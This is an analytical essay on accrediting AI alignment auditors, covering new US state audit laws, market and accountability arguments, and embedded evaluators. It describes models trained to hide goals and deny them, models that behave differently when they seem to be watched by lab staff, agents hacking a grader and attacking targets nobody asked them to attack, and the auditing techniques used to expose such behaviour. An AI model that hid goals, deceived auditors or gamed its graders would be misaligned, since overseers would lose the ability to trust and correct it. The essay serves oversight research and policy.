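# Should Alignment Auditors Be Accredited Before Their Methods Are Proven?

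## What accrediting an alignment auditor would mean

An alignment audit examines an AI model for hidden goals, deception or other tendencies its developer did not intend. Accreditation is formal recognition, by a body with the authority to give it, that an organisation is competent to carry out a given kind of assessment. Researchers at AI companies, non-profits and government institutes already carry out alignment audits, but their methods are new and they disagree about how well those methods work. The question is whether some authority should accredit these auditors anyway.

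Legislators made the question pressing in 2026 by writing audits into law before anyone had agreed what an audit consists of. Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of the major developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September, as StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In November California officials recommended going further, with mandatory independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Yet no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko (2026) pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

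Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's governor, after signing the laws, asked a panel of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. That same month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for choosing "independent verification organisations", the private bodies that are to assess AI systems with the state's approval.

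Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the general problem an evidence dilemma: making rules too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. They are writing about frontier AI policy as a whole, but the dilemma applies closely to accrediting auditors.

### A short imagined audit

Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a model and hires an outside firm of six people to look for tendencies the developer doesn't know about. The model quietly works against AI regulation when users ask for help with politics. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) included this flaw in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours so that researchers could test auditing tools on models with known flaws.

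The firm and the developer first negotiate access. At minimum, the firm gets a chat window. It would rather have the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets), the developer's internal test results, its incident reports and the training data. It also needs people to talk to. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing. Fathom, the sponsor of one of California's laws, observes in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the access an evaluator gets shapes the entire method.

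The auditors then ask the model outright whether it has an agenda. It answers no, as do the AuditBench models, whose makers trained them not to confess. So the auditors try indirect methods. They write the first words of the model's reply and let it complete the sentence. They also have it write the user's next message, because text in the user's voice sometimes contains what training has suppressed in the assistant's. They are careful about who they appear to be, too. In August the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to the person they seem to be talking to, giving more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, Krywko notes, but a careful firm would still have its staff pose as teachers and councillors' aides.

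Six people can read only so many conversations, so the next step is automated. One auditing agent, Petri, expands a short instruction into a conversation of many turns and scores the transcript for anything concerning or bizarre. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it with 106 different instructions on each of their models. In the imagined case, a similar agent requests several hundred pairs of letters to legislators, one letter for a bill to regulate AI and one against. The letters in favour are weaker. A single weak letter could be chance, since a model's output varies from run to run, but the gap persists across the whole set.

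Because the firm has the weights, it can also examine the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder splits this activity into features that a person can often match to a theme, and the auditors check which features become active when regulation comes up. With other tools, they push the activity in the direction that separates honest answers from dishonest ones and check whether the replies change. None of these tools works reliably across all the AuditBench models. In this case the training data helps more, because a search of it finds thousands of synthetic articles describing the model as an opponent of AI laws. Half of the AuditBench models acquired their flaws from similar documents.

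The firm finishes by writing an opinion that records what it looked for, what access it had, what it found and how sure it is. In this case the opinion is easy to write, because the developer can rerun the letters to check the finding. It would be much harder to write if the firm had found nothing. Either the model has no hidden tendency or the auditors missed it, and a reader can't tell which without knowing how often such auditors miss things. Readers are also most likely to rely on the firm's credentials when it finds nothing.

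Accrediting an auditor would not settle what the public gets to read. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the company with a right to publish their findings. Under the proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

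### Why capability tests and compliance checks are different work

Much of what people call AI evaluation measures capability, meaning how well a model performs a set task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators official guidance on this work on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It advises them to define precisely, in advance, what they mean to measure, then to choose suitable test questions and, if the aim is to find the model's limits, to draw out its best performance. An alignment auditor often can't take even the first step. The firm in the imagined case, for example, did not know to ask about regulation.

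The network's guidance explicitly excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in certain ways. It also excludes red-teaming (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses) and the interpretation of results. These limits are sensible for a first manual, but an evaluator could follow it completely without doing the central part of an alignment audit.

Compliance work is even further removed, because it examines the company. Both of California's new laws define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Such an inspector checks whether the developer has a risk policy and follows it. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 practitioners and experts in AI assurance, the wider trade of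 checking whether AI systems deserve trust. Several complained that the standards they work to require only that a process exists. One auditor said of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI work in an organisation, that a company could satisfy some criteria with a tiny effort or an enormous one, and that you could "build a Walmart between the two".

The model that opposes regulation could pass both kinds of check. It might answer graduate-level science questions as well as any competing model, and its developer might have a review board that keeps flawless records.

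Some proposals cover all of this at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would have outside auditors use a developer's confidential information to check whether what it says about safety and security is true, and whether its systems and conduct meet the standards that apply to them. It grades audits on four levels, from a time-limited review of a system to continuous verification that would hold up against deception. An alignment audit is one part of such an audit, and probably the least mature. A firm accredited for "frontier AI auditing" might therefore be excellent at checking security controls but mediocre at finding hidden goals, so anyone drafting an accreditation scheme has to decide whether one certificate should cover both.

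### Person, firm, method, licence

"Credential" is the general word for any of these approvals. Certification is a statement that a person, process or product meets set criteria. Below, it refers to persons unless otherwise noted. Licensing is a legal rule that only approved persons or firms may do the work. Approving a method is a separate step, and it is the one people most often assume has already been taken when they see any of the other approvals.

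| | Who grants it | What the grantor checks | What its loss would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying a person | A professional or training body | Courses, exams, sometimes experience | A title; the holder can keep working unless clients or the law insist on it |
| Accrediting a firm | A national accreditation body, a state agency or an industry body | Competence, independence and procedures, usually against a written standard | Contracts that call for an accredited firm |
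| Certifying a method | A standards body or regulator; for alignment audits, nobody yet | How often the method finds what it should, and how often it raises a false alarm | Every firm that relies on the method must replace it, and earlier findings come into doubt |
| Licensing | A government, under a statute | Whatever the statute lists, which may be little | The right to do the work at all |

Groves and colleagues note that practitioners sometimes use "certification" and "accreditation" interchangeably. The two are easy to confuse because one body approves another to give approvals. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, accredits firms such as BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Its assessors observe the certifiers at work, and in September 2025 a first group of seven certifiers was close to accreditation, with twelve more behind them. A company certified by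 an accredited firm can truthfully advertise an accredited certificate for AI, but the certificate covers its management system, and nobody involved needs to have checked a model for hidden goals.

Bodies that examine individuals are accredited in a similar way. TRECCERT, a company that certifies people in ISO/IEC 42001, is accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify persons. That standard requires secure and reliable exams, impartial decisions, periodic recertification and an assessment based on a valid "job and practice analysis", a study of what competent people in the job do. The last requirement would be hard to meet for alignment auditing. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that assurance needs technical, legal and risk-management knowledge but disagreed about how to turn that into practice. One said the methods for evaluating AI agents, which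 act with some autonomy, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. An exam written for one generation of systems could therefore be out of date when the next arrives.

The argument for accrediting firms is better than the argument for certifying individuals. Chiodo holds that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, since a role with no counterpart among the auditors goes unaudited. Practitioners similarly told Groves and colleagues that no one person is likely to have deep expertise in everything the work requires. Certifying one employee of the imagined firm would provide little evidence of the other five people's expertise.

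Assessing a firm separately from its methods is harder in practice than in theory. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory that develops its own method has to validate it by producing evidence that the method suits its purpose. An accreditor of alignment auditors could require the same. It would then need evidence of method validity, the degree to which an audit method detects what its users say it detects, with known error rates. Without this requirement, the accreditor would be vouching only for the firm's staff, independence and record-keeping.

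California's two laws belong in different rows of the table. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate organisations that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This is close to accrediting a firm, and it relies heavily on the designated experts' judgement about which methods to use. AB 1405 is closer to licensing, because from January 2029 no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit, according to CalMatters. Covered audits concern compliance with state law, so a laboratory that probes a model for hidden goals out of scientific interest would seem to need no registration.

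### The credentials that already exist

Individuals can choose from several credentials in AI auditing and governance. BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has drawn on its experience with privacy staff to build a course and certificate in AI governance, as Groves and colleagues describe. ISACA, the professional body for information-systems auditors, offers an AI audit credential to people who already hold an audit qualification. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) found that an association of algorithmic auditors also runs a certificate programme. They expected more programmes to appear and worried that sellers would compete by making them cheaper and quicker.

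Firms have fewer schemes to choose from. Besides the UKAS scheme, CREST launched an accreditation in August 2026 for cybersecurity companies that test systems built on generative AI (Tarre, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, 2026). Singapore plans to certify private AI testing firms, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).

The subjects of these credentials give little reason to think that any of them tests whether someone can find misalignment in a frontier model. The IAPP's certificate covers governance, and the ISO/IEC 42001 credentials cover management systems. CREST's is the closest in technique, because security testers also try to make a model misbehave, but they want to know what an attacker can make the system do, while alignment auditors want to know what it tends to do with no attacker present. The BABL AI and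 ForHumanity programmes are aimed at auditors, but "AI auditor" includes people who check hiring software for bias, a job with established measures and a legal definition of the harm.

A holder of any of these credentials may be very good at alignment auditing, but the credential is only weak evidence of it. A practical exam, in which candidates examine models with flaws known only to the examiners, would provide strong evidence. A client who cares about hidden goals should ask the certifying body for results from such an exam before paying extra for a credentialed auditor.

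### Where the positions divide

People who favour accrediting auditors now argue that mandatory audits need a minimum standard of competence, and that the profession will mature faster with one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends accreditation systems and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American regulator of financial auditors, according to Altiorem's summary of the paper. People who would rather wait argue that nobody can certify competence in a practice that lacks objective standards. For that reason, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the state's auditor registry "premature" at a hearing that Citizen Portal covered. A third group favours a credential that covers only what auditors can demonstrate today and lapses unless they demonstrate it again.

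These camps disagree about whether the methods work well enough for a credential to mean anything. They also disagree about whether an early credential would keep today's techniques in place through rules, training courses and investment, even after better ones arrive. Some expect the public to understand what an accredited audit does and doesn't show, while others expect people to assume the audited system is safe. The camps also differ over what legal effect the credential should have, from a listing on a register to a defence against a lawsuit.

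## The case for accrediting auditors now

Most people who argue for early accreditation work for organisations that would hold the credential, train people for it or sell to those who hold it. That is a reason to check their arguments closely, though people who work in auditing also know where it goes wrong. The arguments concern quality, accountability, independence and timing, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

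### When buyers cannot tell who is good

In July 2026 Fathom, the advocacy group that sponsored one of California's two laws, published interviews with three people from AI assurance firms. One of them, Shea Brown, said he would build accreditation first. Clients, he said, "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". They can read LinkedIn profiles that "sound amazing", but they can't find out from outside whether a firm has ever done this work. Brown is the founder and chief executive of BABL AI, which sells audits and auditor training, so a formal scheme could bring him business for both.

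The other two interviewees, Rumman Chowdhury and Patrick Sullivan, would work under whatever rules emerged, but neither put accreditation first. Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence PBC, said that if the field is to have experts it needs "something to assess them against". Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, wants accreditors to oversee the audit firms and make sure they all follow the same rules.

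Brown's complaint fits a model from *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper about used cars. Only sellers know which cars are bad, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they withdraw, the average car gets worse and buyers offer even less.

Suppose a careful alignment audit costs a firm $1 million and is worth $1.3 million to a buyer, while a quick one costs $200,000 and is worth $300,000. Half the firms are careful. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800,000, the average value of the two audits. Careful firms would lose $200,000 on every job at that price, so they leave the market or switch to quick audits. Once buyers realise that only quick audits are left, they will pay at most $300,000. Nobody sells careful audits, even though each would be worth $300,000 more than it costs.

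Starting with a higher share of careful firms helps the market only briefly. If 70% of firms are careful, the average audit is worth $1 million, and a careful firm charging that price just breaks even. But a quick firm makes $800,000 a job at the same price, so every careful firm has a strong reason to become a quick one.

A minimum standard keeps quick firms from lowering the average value of an audit. Suppose firms need accreditation to sell audits, only careful firms can qualify, and meeting the requirements adds $100,000 to the cost of each audit. Buyers would then expect an audit to be worth $1.3 million, and careful firms would need $1.1 million to do one, so the two sides could agree on a price.

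The lemons argument assumes that only careful firms pass accreditation. If quick firms pass just as easily, buyers still expect an audit to be worth $800,000, and every firm must pay an extra $100,000. If some quick firms pass, careful firms must make up 80% of the accredited market before the price reaches $1.1 million. Starting from an even split, the accreditor would have to reject at least three in every four quick firms while accepting every careful one. So the argument supports accreditation only if the accreditor can sort auditors much better than their clients can.

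Brown's own remarks suggest how hard that would be. He calls the field "the Wild West" and says it has no hard standards for sufficient testing. Chowdhury says she works out what "good" means with the client in every engagement. This leaves open what an accreditor would examine people on. Fathom says standards should be "floors, not ceilings", listing what any evaluation must address, and Chowdhury would have them state the goals of an evaluation without prescribing the tests. Such standards could exclude a firm that has no technical staff or never asks for the training data, but they couldn't distinguish a firm that finds hidden goals from one that looks in the same places and misses them.

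Buyers already rely partly on reputation to choose auditors. According to Fathom, a very large company that wants an AI evaluation calls one of a handful of recognised names, which works for the company but can't serve a growing market. Reputation is also a poor guide to an auditor's skill at finding hidden goals. Unlike the buyer of a bad car, who finds out within weeks, the buyer of an alignment audit may never learn that it missed something.

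Akerlof's model also assumes that the buyer wants a good product. A developer that pays for an audit of its own model may prefer a clean report, and then the careful firm loses the job even if everyone knows which firm is careful. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this "opinion shopping". Supporters of accreditation reply that other people rely on the audit too. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026), written in support of the FRONTIER Act, argued that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and that independent verification would provide one. An insurer wants an accurate audit because it pays if the audit is wrong. A law that requires an audit can also require the auditor to be accredited, and then the developer's preference for cheap audits matters less.

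Somebody still has to choose the height of the floor. Hayne Leland, who extended Akerlof's model to licensing in 1979, concluded that a profession left to set its own minimum is more likely to set it too high than too low. Firms already inside the profession gain from a high floor because it keeps competitors out. (Whether licensing has in fact raised quality in other fields is a separate, empirical question.)

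### Giving the auditor something to lose

An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to go easy on its client, but less so if it could lose a credential for doing it. Suppose that softening a report would keep a contract worth $2 million in profit, and that inspectors catch one softened report in ten. Honesty pays only if losing the credential would cost the firm more than $20 million. If inspectors catch one in fifty, that loss would have to exceed $100 million. The threat of revocation therefore deters auditors only if the credential brings in a lot of work and competent inspectors check the auditors' work.

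*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, has a plan for both. Miles Brundage of AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, led more than 40 authors. Several come from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models and could expect to hold the credential. Others work for UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, and for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in audits that insurers can use. The paper notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

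Its accreditation programme would have tiers. Everyone would start with a foundation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialities. Possible endorsements include alignment, biosecurity, cybersecurity and "control", which means limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. A firm could earn accreditation through its credentialed staff and quality management. People without the credential could still join an audit in a limited role, such as technical analysis, to gain experience. The recommendation lists alignment as a possible endorsement but doesn't describe an exam for it.

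A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would oversee the programme. It would set baseline standards, subject to government approval, and inspect the audit firms. It could fine them, refer serious cases to the authorities or take away their accreditation. To keep the industry from capturing it, much of its board would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments might appoint members.

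The paper's four grades of audit, the "AI Assurance Levels", show readers how much an auditor has taken on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can speak to | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, over a limited time, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
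| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions and ongoing monitoring | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The paper explains why the upper levels are out of reach. An auditor would need to know that the company had left nothing important out, and even small acts can matter enormously. An employee might disable a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Monitoring would also have to be continuous without exposing the company's secrets. For now, the paper recommends research and early pilots.

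That leaves a gap for alignment in particular. In January the paper estimated that it would be "at least a few months" before AI systems could plan sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was describing a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked outside targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Hacking a grader is cruder than deceiving an auditor over weeks, but it is a step in that direction. An alignment endorsement issued today would cover work at the two lower levels, where the auditor still takes a good deal on trust.

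An overseer also has to be able to recognise a bad alignment audit. Accounting fraud tends to surface when a company runs out of money, but there may be no comparable event that exposes a model's hidden goals. Revoking accreditation whenever a flaw turns up later will punish careful firms for the limits of their tools, while revoking it only for skipped steps will lead firms to concentrate on the steps rather than the audit's purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* anticipates the second problem and recommends that the goals of an audit stay fixed while the practices change. It suggests that a second auditor with the same access could repeat the work, and that watchdogs could measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

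Repeating an audit is a good way to catch a lazy or compromised auditor, which is the concern behind the accountability argument. It is much less useful when both auditors share a blind spot. Two honest firms with the same weak tools will both clear the model, and their agreement may look like confirmation.

The overseer must also be willing to act. Krywko reports that qualified people are hard to find, and an agency overseeing only four or five capable firms will hesitate to close one, especially if the law requires every major developer to have an audit that year. The paper proposes enlarging the supply of qualified people, for example by training academic researchers who already have many of the technical skills. That seems right, but it means the threat of revocation would be weakest in the scheme's first years.

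### Taking the choice away from the developer

An auditor has divided loyalties when the company it examines selects and pays it, however strict the credential. Sullivan told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always carry a perception of lost impartiality. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, sets out a way to end this arrangement. Garcia and Siegel Singh observe that nobody would accept a car maker's own word on crash safety, yet claims about AI safety rest on tests by the developer or a vendor it chooses.

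They want a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum benchmarks and oversee them directly. Developers who opted in would pay fees to support the system. When one needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign an accredited firm. The firm's next job would also come from the clearinghouse, so it would have less to gain from pleasing the developer it just audited. The federation is a policy non-profit that doesn't sell audits, and its interest is in getting Congress to adopt the idea.

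Accreditation matters more when a clearinghouse assigns auditors than when developers choose their own. A developer that picks its auditor can form its own view of the firm's competence, but one that must admit whichever firm the clearinghouse sends needs some assurance that the firm can do the work and protect confidential information. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a pooled fund that would also have to define who qualifies before it could pay independent assessors. The plan suggests a track record in attacking models to find their weaknesses, good internal security and a list of approved methods that can change as the technology does.

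Garcia and Siegel Singh argue against having a government agency do the audits itself because recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, constrain the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and because partisan influence over agencies has grown. But a federal clearinghouse would be open to the same influence. An administration could press it to accredit friendly firms or to send a particular auditor to a company the administration disliked. The memo's division of labour gives partial protection, because private firms would do the testing, and a political appointee could interfere with the assignments but would not write the findings. Assigning auditors at random from the accredited list and publishing a record of who audited whom would add to that protection.

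A simpler weakness of the opt-in fee is that the developer most in need of scrutiny can decline to pay. State mandates such as the one in Illinois could fix this, as could government purchasing rules, which *Frontier AI Auditing* favours as a middle course between a general mandate and doing nothing.

Payment is only one of the ties between auditors and developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked for loopholes in the standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires disclosure when a competitor owns an evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling it. It also can't prevent an evaluator from softening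 its findings to get invited back. Bak-Coleman illustrates these points with invented characters, so the essay shows what the rules would allow and doesn't document a corrupt evaluation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* offers AEF-1 as one standard for judging assessments, so an accreditor that adopted AEF-1 unchanged would give official backing to its loopholes. Supporters of accreditation can fairly reply that the loopholes are a reason to write better rules and have someone enforce them. The paper calls for cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors in either direction, and under the clearinghouse a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor by inviting it back.

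Strict rules would, however, shrink an already small pool of auditors. An earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced the overlaps among the forum's members. Many of those members grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser at Transluce, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists Dattani as an author from the AI Underwriting Company. These ties are not improper, but rules as strict as those for accountants might disqualify most of the people who know how to look for hidden goals.

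### Audits that won't wait for a standard

Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, an account of an event its coalition held for legislative staff in December 2025, argues, "We cannot wait for failure." The United States built much of its financial auditing system after the crash of 1929 and the Enron scandal, and Fathom wants AI auditing in place before a comparable failure. Legislators who act early lack one advantage that those after Enron had, which was knowing what had gone wrong. Supporters of early accreditation reply, more practically, that the audits have already started and the developers are deciding who does them.

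Amodei's plan for "embedded evaluators" is the clearest example. He called on every frontier developer to give these evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment in both the training process and finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted one of his reasons: Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

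Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator. Accenture, the consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and carry out alignment assessments. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. It also acknowledged that no standards govern what embedded evaluators may see or how they report.

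METR followed in October, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained what the company looks for. Evaluators need expertise in frontier models, including the ways an evaluation can go wrong. They should hold no equity in the developer and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and also decided that Accenture, a contractor that is one of its biggest customers, could serve. That decision may well have been right, but outsiders have no independent judgement to compare with Anthropic's. A public accreditor would supply one.

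Evaluators have also been writing rules. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo would be a natural candidate for this work, since it tests models for scheming, or covertly acting against their developers to pursue unintended goals. Apollo says some developers have published their own principles. The likely auditors and the developers they will audit are therefore setting the terms themselves.

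Legislation may soon make those terms matter more. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing by "qualified third parties", modeled on aviation safety, The Decoder reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) included auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI. A law that requires qualified auditors needs someone to decide who is qualified, and Anthropic has a stake in that decision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that the company was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his September proposal, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

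Other critics think the main problem is power, which a credential wouldn't address. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An embedded evaluator works inside the company by permission, unlike a bank supervisor, who answers to the state. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that Amodei's arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo made the same point with the example of Friday night staff drinks, after which auditors are almost friends with the people they have to criticise.

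Accreditation could give an evaluator more bargaining power, though not the authority that Gyges has in mind. When Anthropic made its commitment, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that evaluators would publish without the company's editorial control. Two months later, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR had at least secured the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

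A less established evaluator might not have won that right, or might have given it up to get the job. If accreditation required every auditor to insist on it, no developer could find an accredited firm willing to sign without it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Setting such terms is perhaps the best thing an early scheme could do, and it requires no agreement about which methods detect hidden goals. Rules on equity, job offers and who pays don't require that agreement either.

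The argument from timing is weaker for technical competence. An accreditor that had to approve alignment auditors this winter would look for a track record, and the firms with the most experience of frontier models are those that developers have given access to them. The first list of accredited auditors might therefore closely match the firms developers had already chosen.

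## The case for waiting until the methods are better

People who want to wait point out that there is no agreement on what auditors can do. If there were, it would matter less that the first accredited auditors were the developers' own choices. People who hold this view can want more audits next month and still oppose the credential, because they think an official certificate would hide a disagreement that auditors ought to have in public.

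Some of those who argue for waiting have an interest in delay. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose witness objected to the state's auditor registry, speaks for businesses that might have to pay for audits. Better arguments come from alignment researchers, auditors and the British government, which badly wants the audit trade to grow.

### A field without an agreed test

Researchers who think alignment is too young for fixed rules often call it "preparadigmatic". The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that people in a mature science share a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and model solutions that they use to choose problems and judge whether they have solved them. A preparadigmatic field has no agreed problems, methods or tests of success. One of Kuhn's examples was the study of electricity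 in the early eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many theories as serious experimenters.

*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short page on the work of the research group Dovetail, says that people often call AI alignment as a whole pre-paradigmatic, though researchers roughly agree on the cluster of problems that need a paradigm. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* applies the idea to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network operates by examining its parts. Engineers understand microprocessors completely, for example, but someone who studied one as neuroscientists study brain damage, disabling parts one at a time to see what fails, would learn very little about how it works. An auditor who switches off a feature inside a language model and watches the answers change may learn just as little about how the model works.

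Even the scope of the field is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from the idea that AI safety research is any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It argues that, in practice, researchers and governance organisations use the term more narrowly and often treat work on some harms as marginal. Anyone who writes a syllabus for alignment auditors has to decide what to include, and specialists in the areas left out will lose work.

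Sharkey (2025) argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that interpretability does have a paradigm and has gone through two waves of work within it. The second wave, Sharkey argued, had recently entered what Kuhn called a crisis, when results that don't fit the paradigm start to pile up. That wave's signature tool was the sparse autoencoder, which the firm in the imagined audit used to look inside the model.

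Accrediting auditors now risks certifying them in methods that researchers may soon come to doubt. An accrediting body that wrote its syllabus in early 2024 would probably have put sparse autoencoders near the centre of it. By June 2025 Sharkey, who had helped to pioneer the method, was describing the work built on it as a research programme in crisis.

Alignment auditing in 2026 fits Kuhn's description less well than alignment research does. Auditors agree that the problem is to find out whether a given model has tendencies its developer didn't intend. Their techniques overlap enough that one firm's staff would recognise most of what another's were doing. They also share exercises, which use models with planted flaws. Kuhn thought that paradigms often begin with an achievement that others copy, and finding a planted flaw might be one. But auditors still disagree about whether success on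 planted flaws carries over to unplanted ones. Even without a grand theory of alignment, a certifier needs a test of success so that it knows which candidates to fail.

The test is hard to devise because a clean audit is a claim that something is absent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contrasts this with mainstream AI research, where a developer only has to show what a system can do. Suppose an auditor holds 3,000 varied conversations with a model and none goes wrong. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both. Even then, a model that has a million conversations a day could go wrong up to about 1,000 times a day.

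Navaie also looked at how often alignment researchers check one another's work. In a pilot sample of ten papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is tiny, Navaie coded it alone, and the papers report alignment research rather than audits of particular models. Even so, the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously, so the researchers seem candid about what they don't know, but they seldom get anyone else to check their claims. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for documenting safety claims so that outsiders can check them. The code deliberately does not certify that any system is safe.

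### How a provisional list becomes permanent

Supporters of delay worry most about what happens once a certificate exists. Suppose a certifying body writes its first syllabus in 2027. An exam needs questions with right answers, so the syllabus specifies how to run an auditing agent, how to interpret a sparse autoencoder, and how many transcripts to sample. Training companies then spend months building courses, practice models, and marking schemes around it.

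Then the people who rely on audits copy the list. According to *One year on* (2026), a conference programme from the British technology trade association techUK, insurers already consider assurance when they decide on coverage, investors want evidence of it before they invest, and procurement teams increasingly make AI governance a condition of contract. Few of these buyers are likely to employ anyone who can judge an audit technique, so the easy course is to require whatever the certifying body requires. Audit firms respond by buying the software and hiring people who took the courses.

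A few years later, the list of methods comes up for revision. The certifying body wants experienced people on the committee, and those people hold the credential, so they will be voting on whether their own training still counts. They could vote in good faith to keep the list, because they know its methods best and have seen them find problems.

Economists call this lock-in. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) illustrated it with the typewriter keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most machines had, offices bought the machines that most typists could use, and retraining cost money. David thought the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936 was better. Offices kept QWERTY even though, in US Navy tests, the gain in speed from switching had apparently repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

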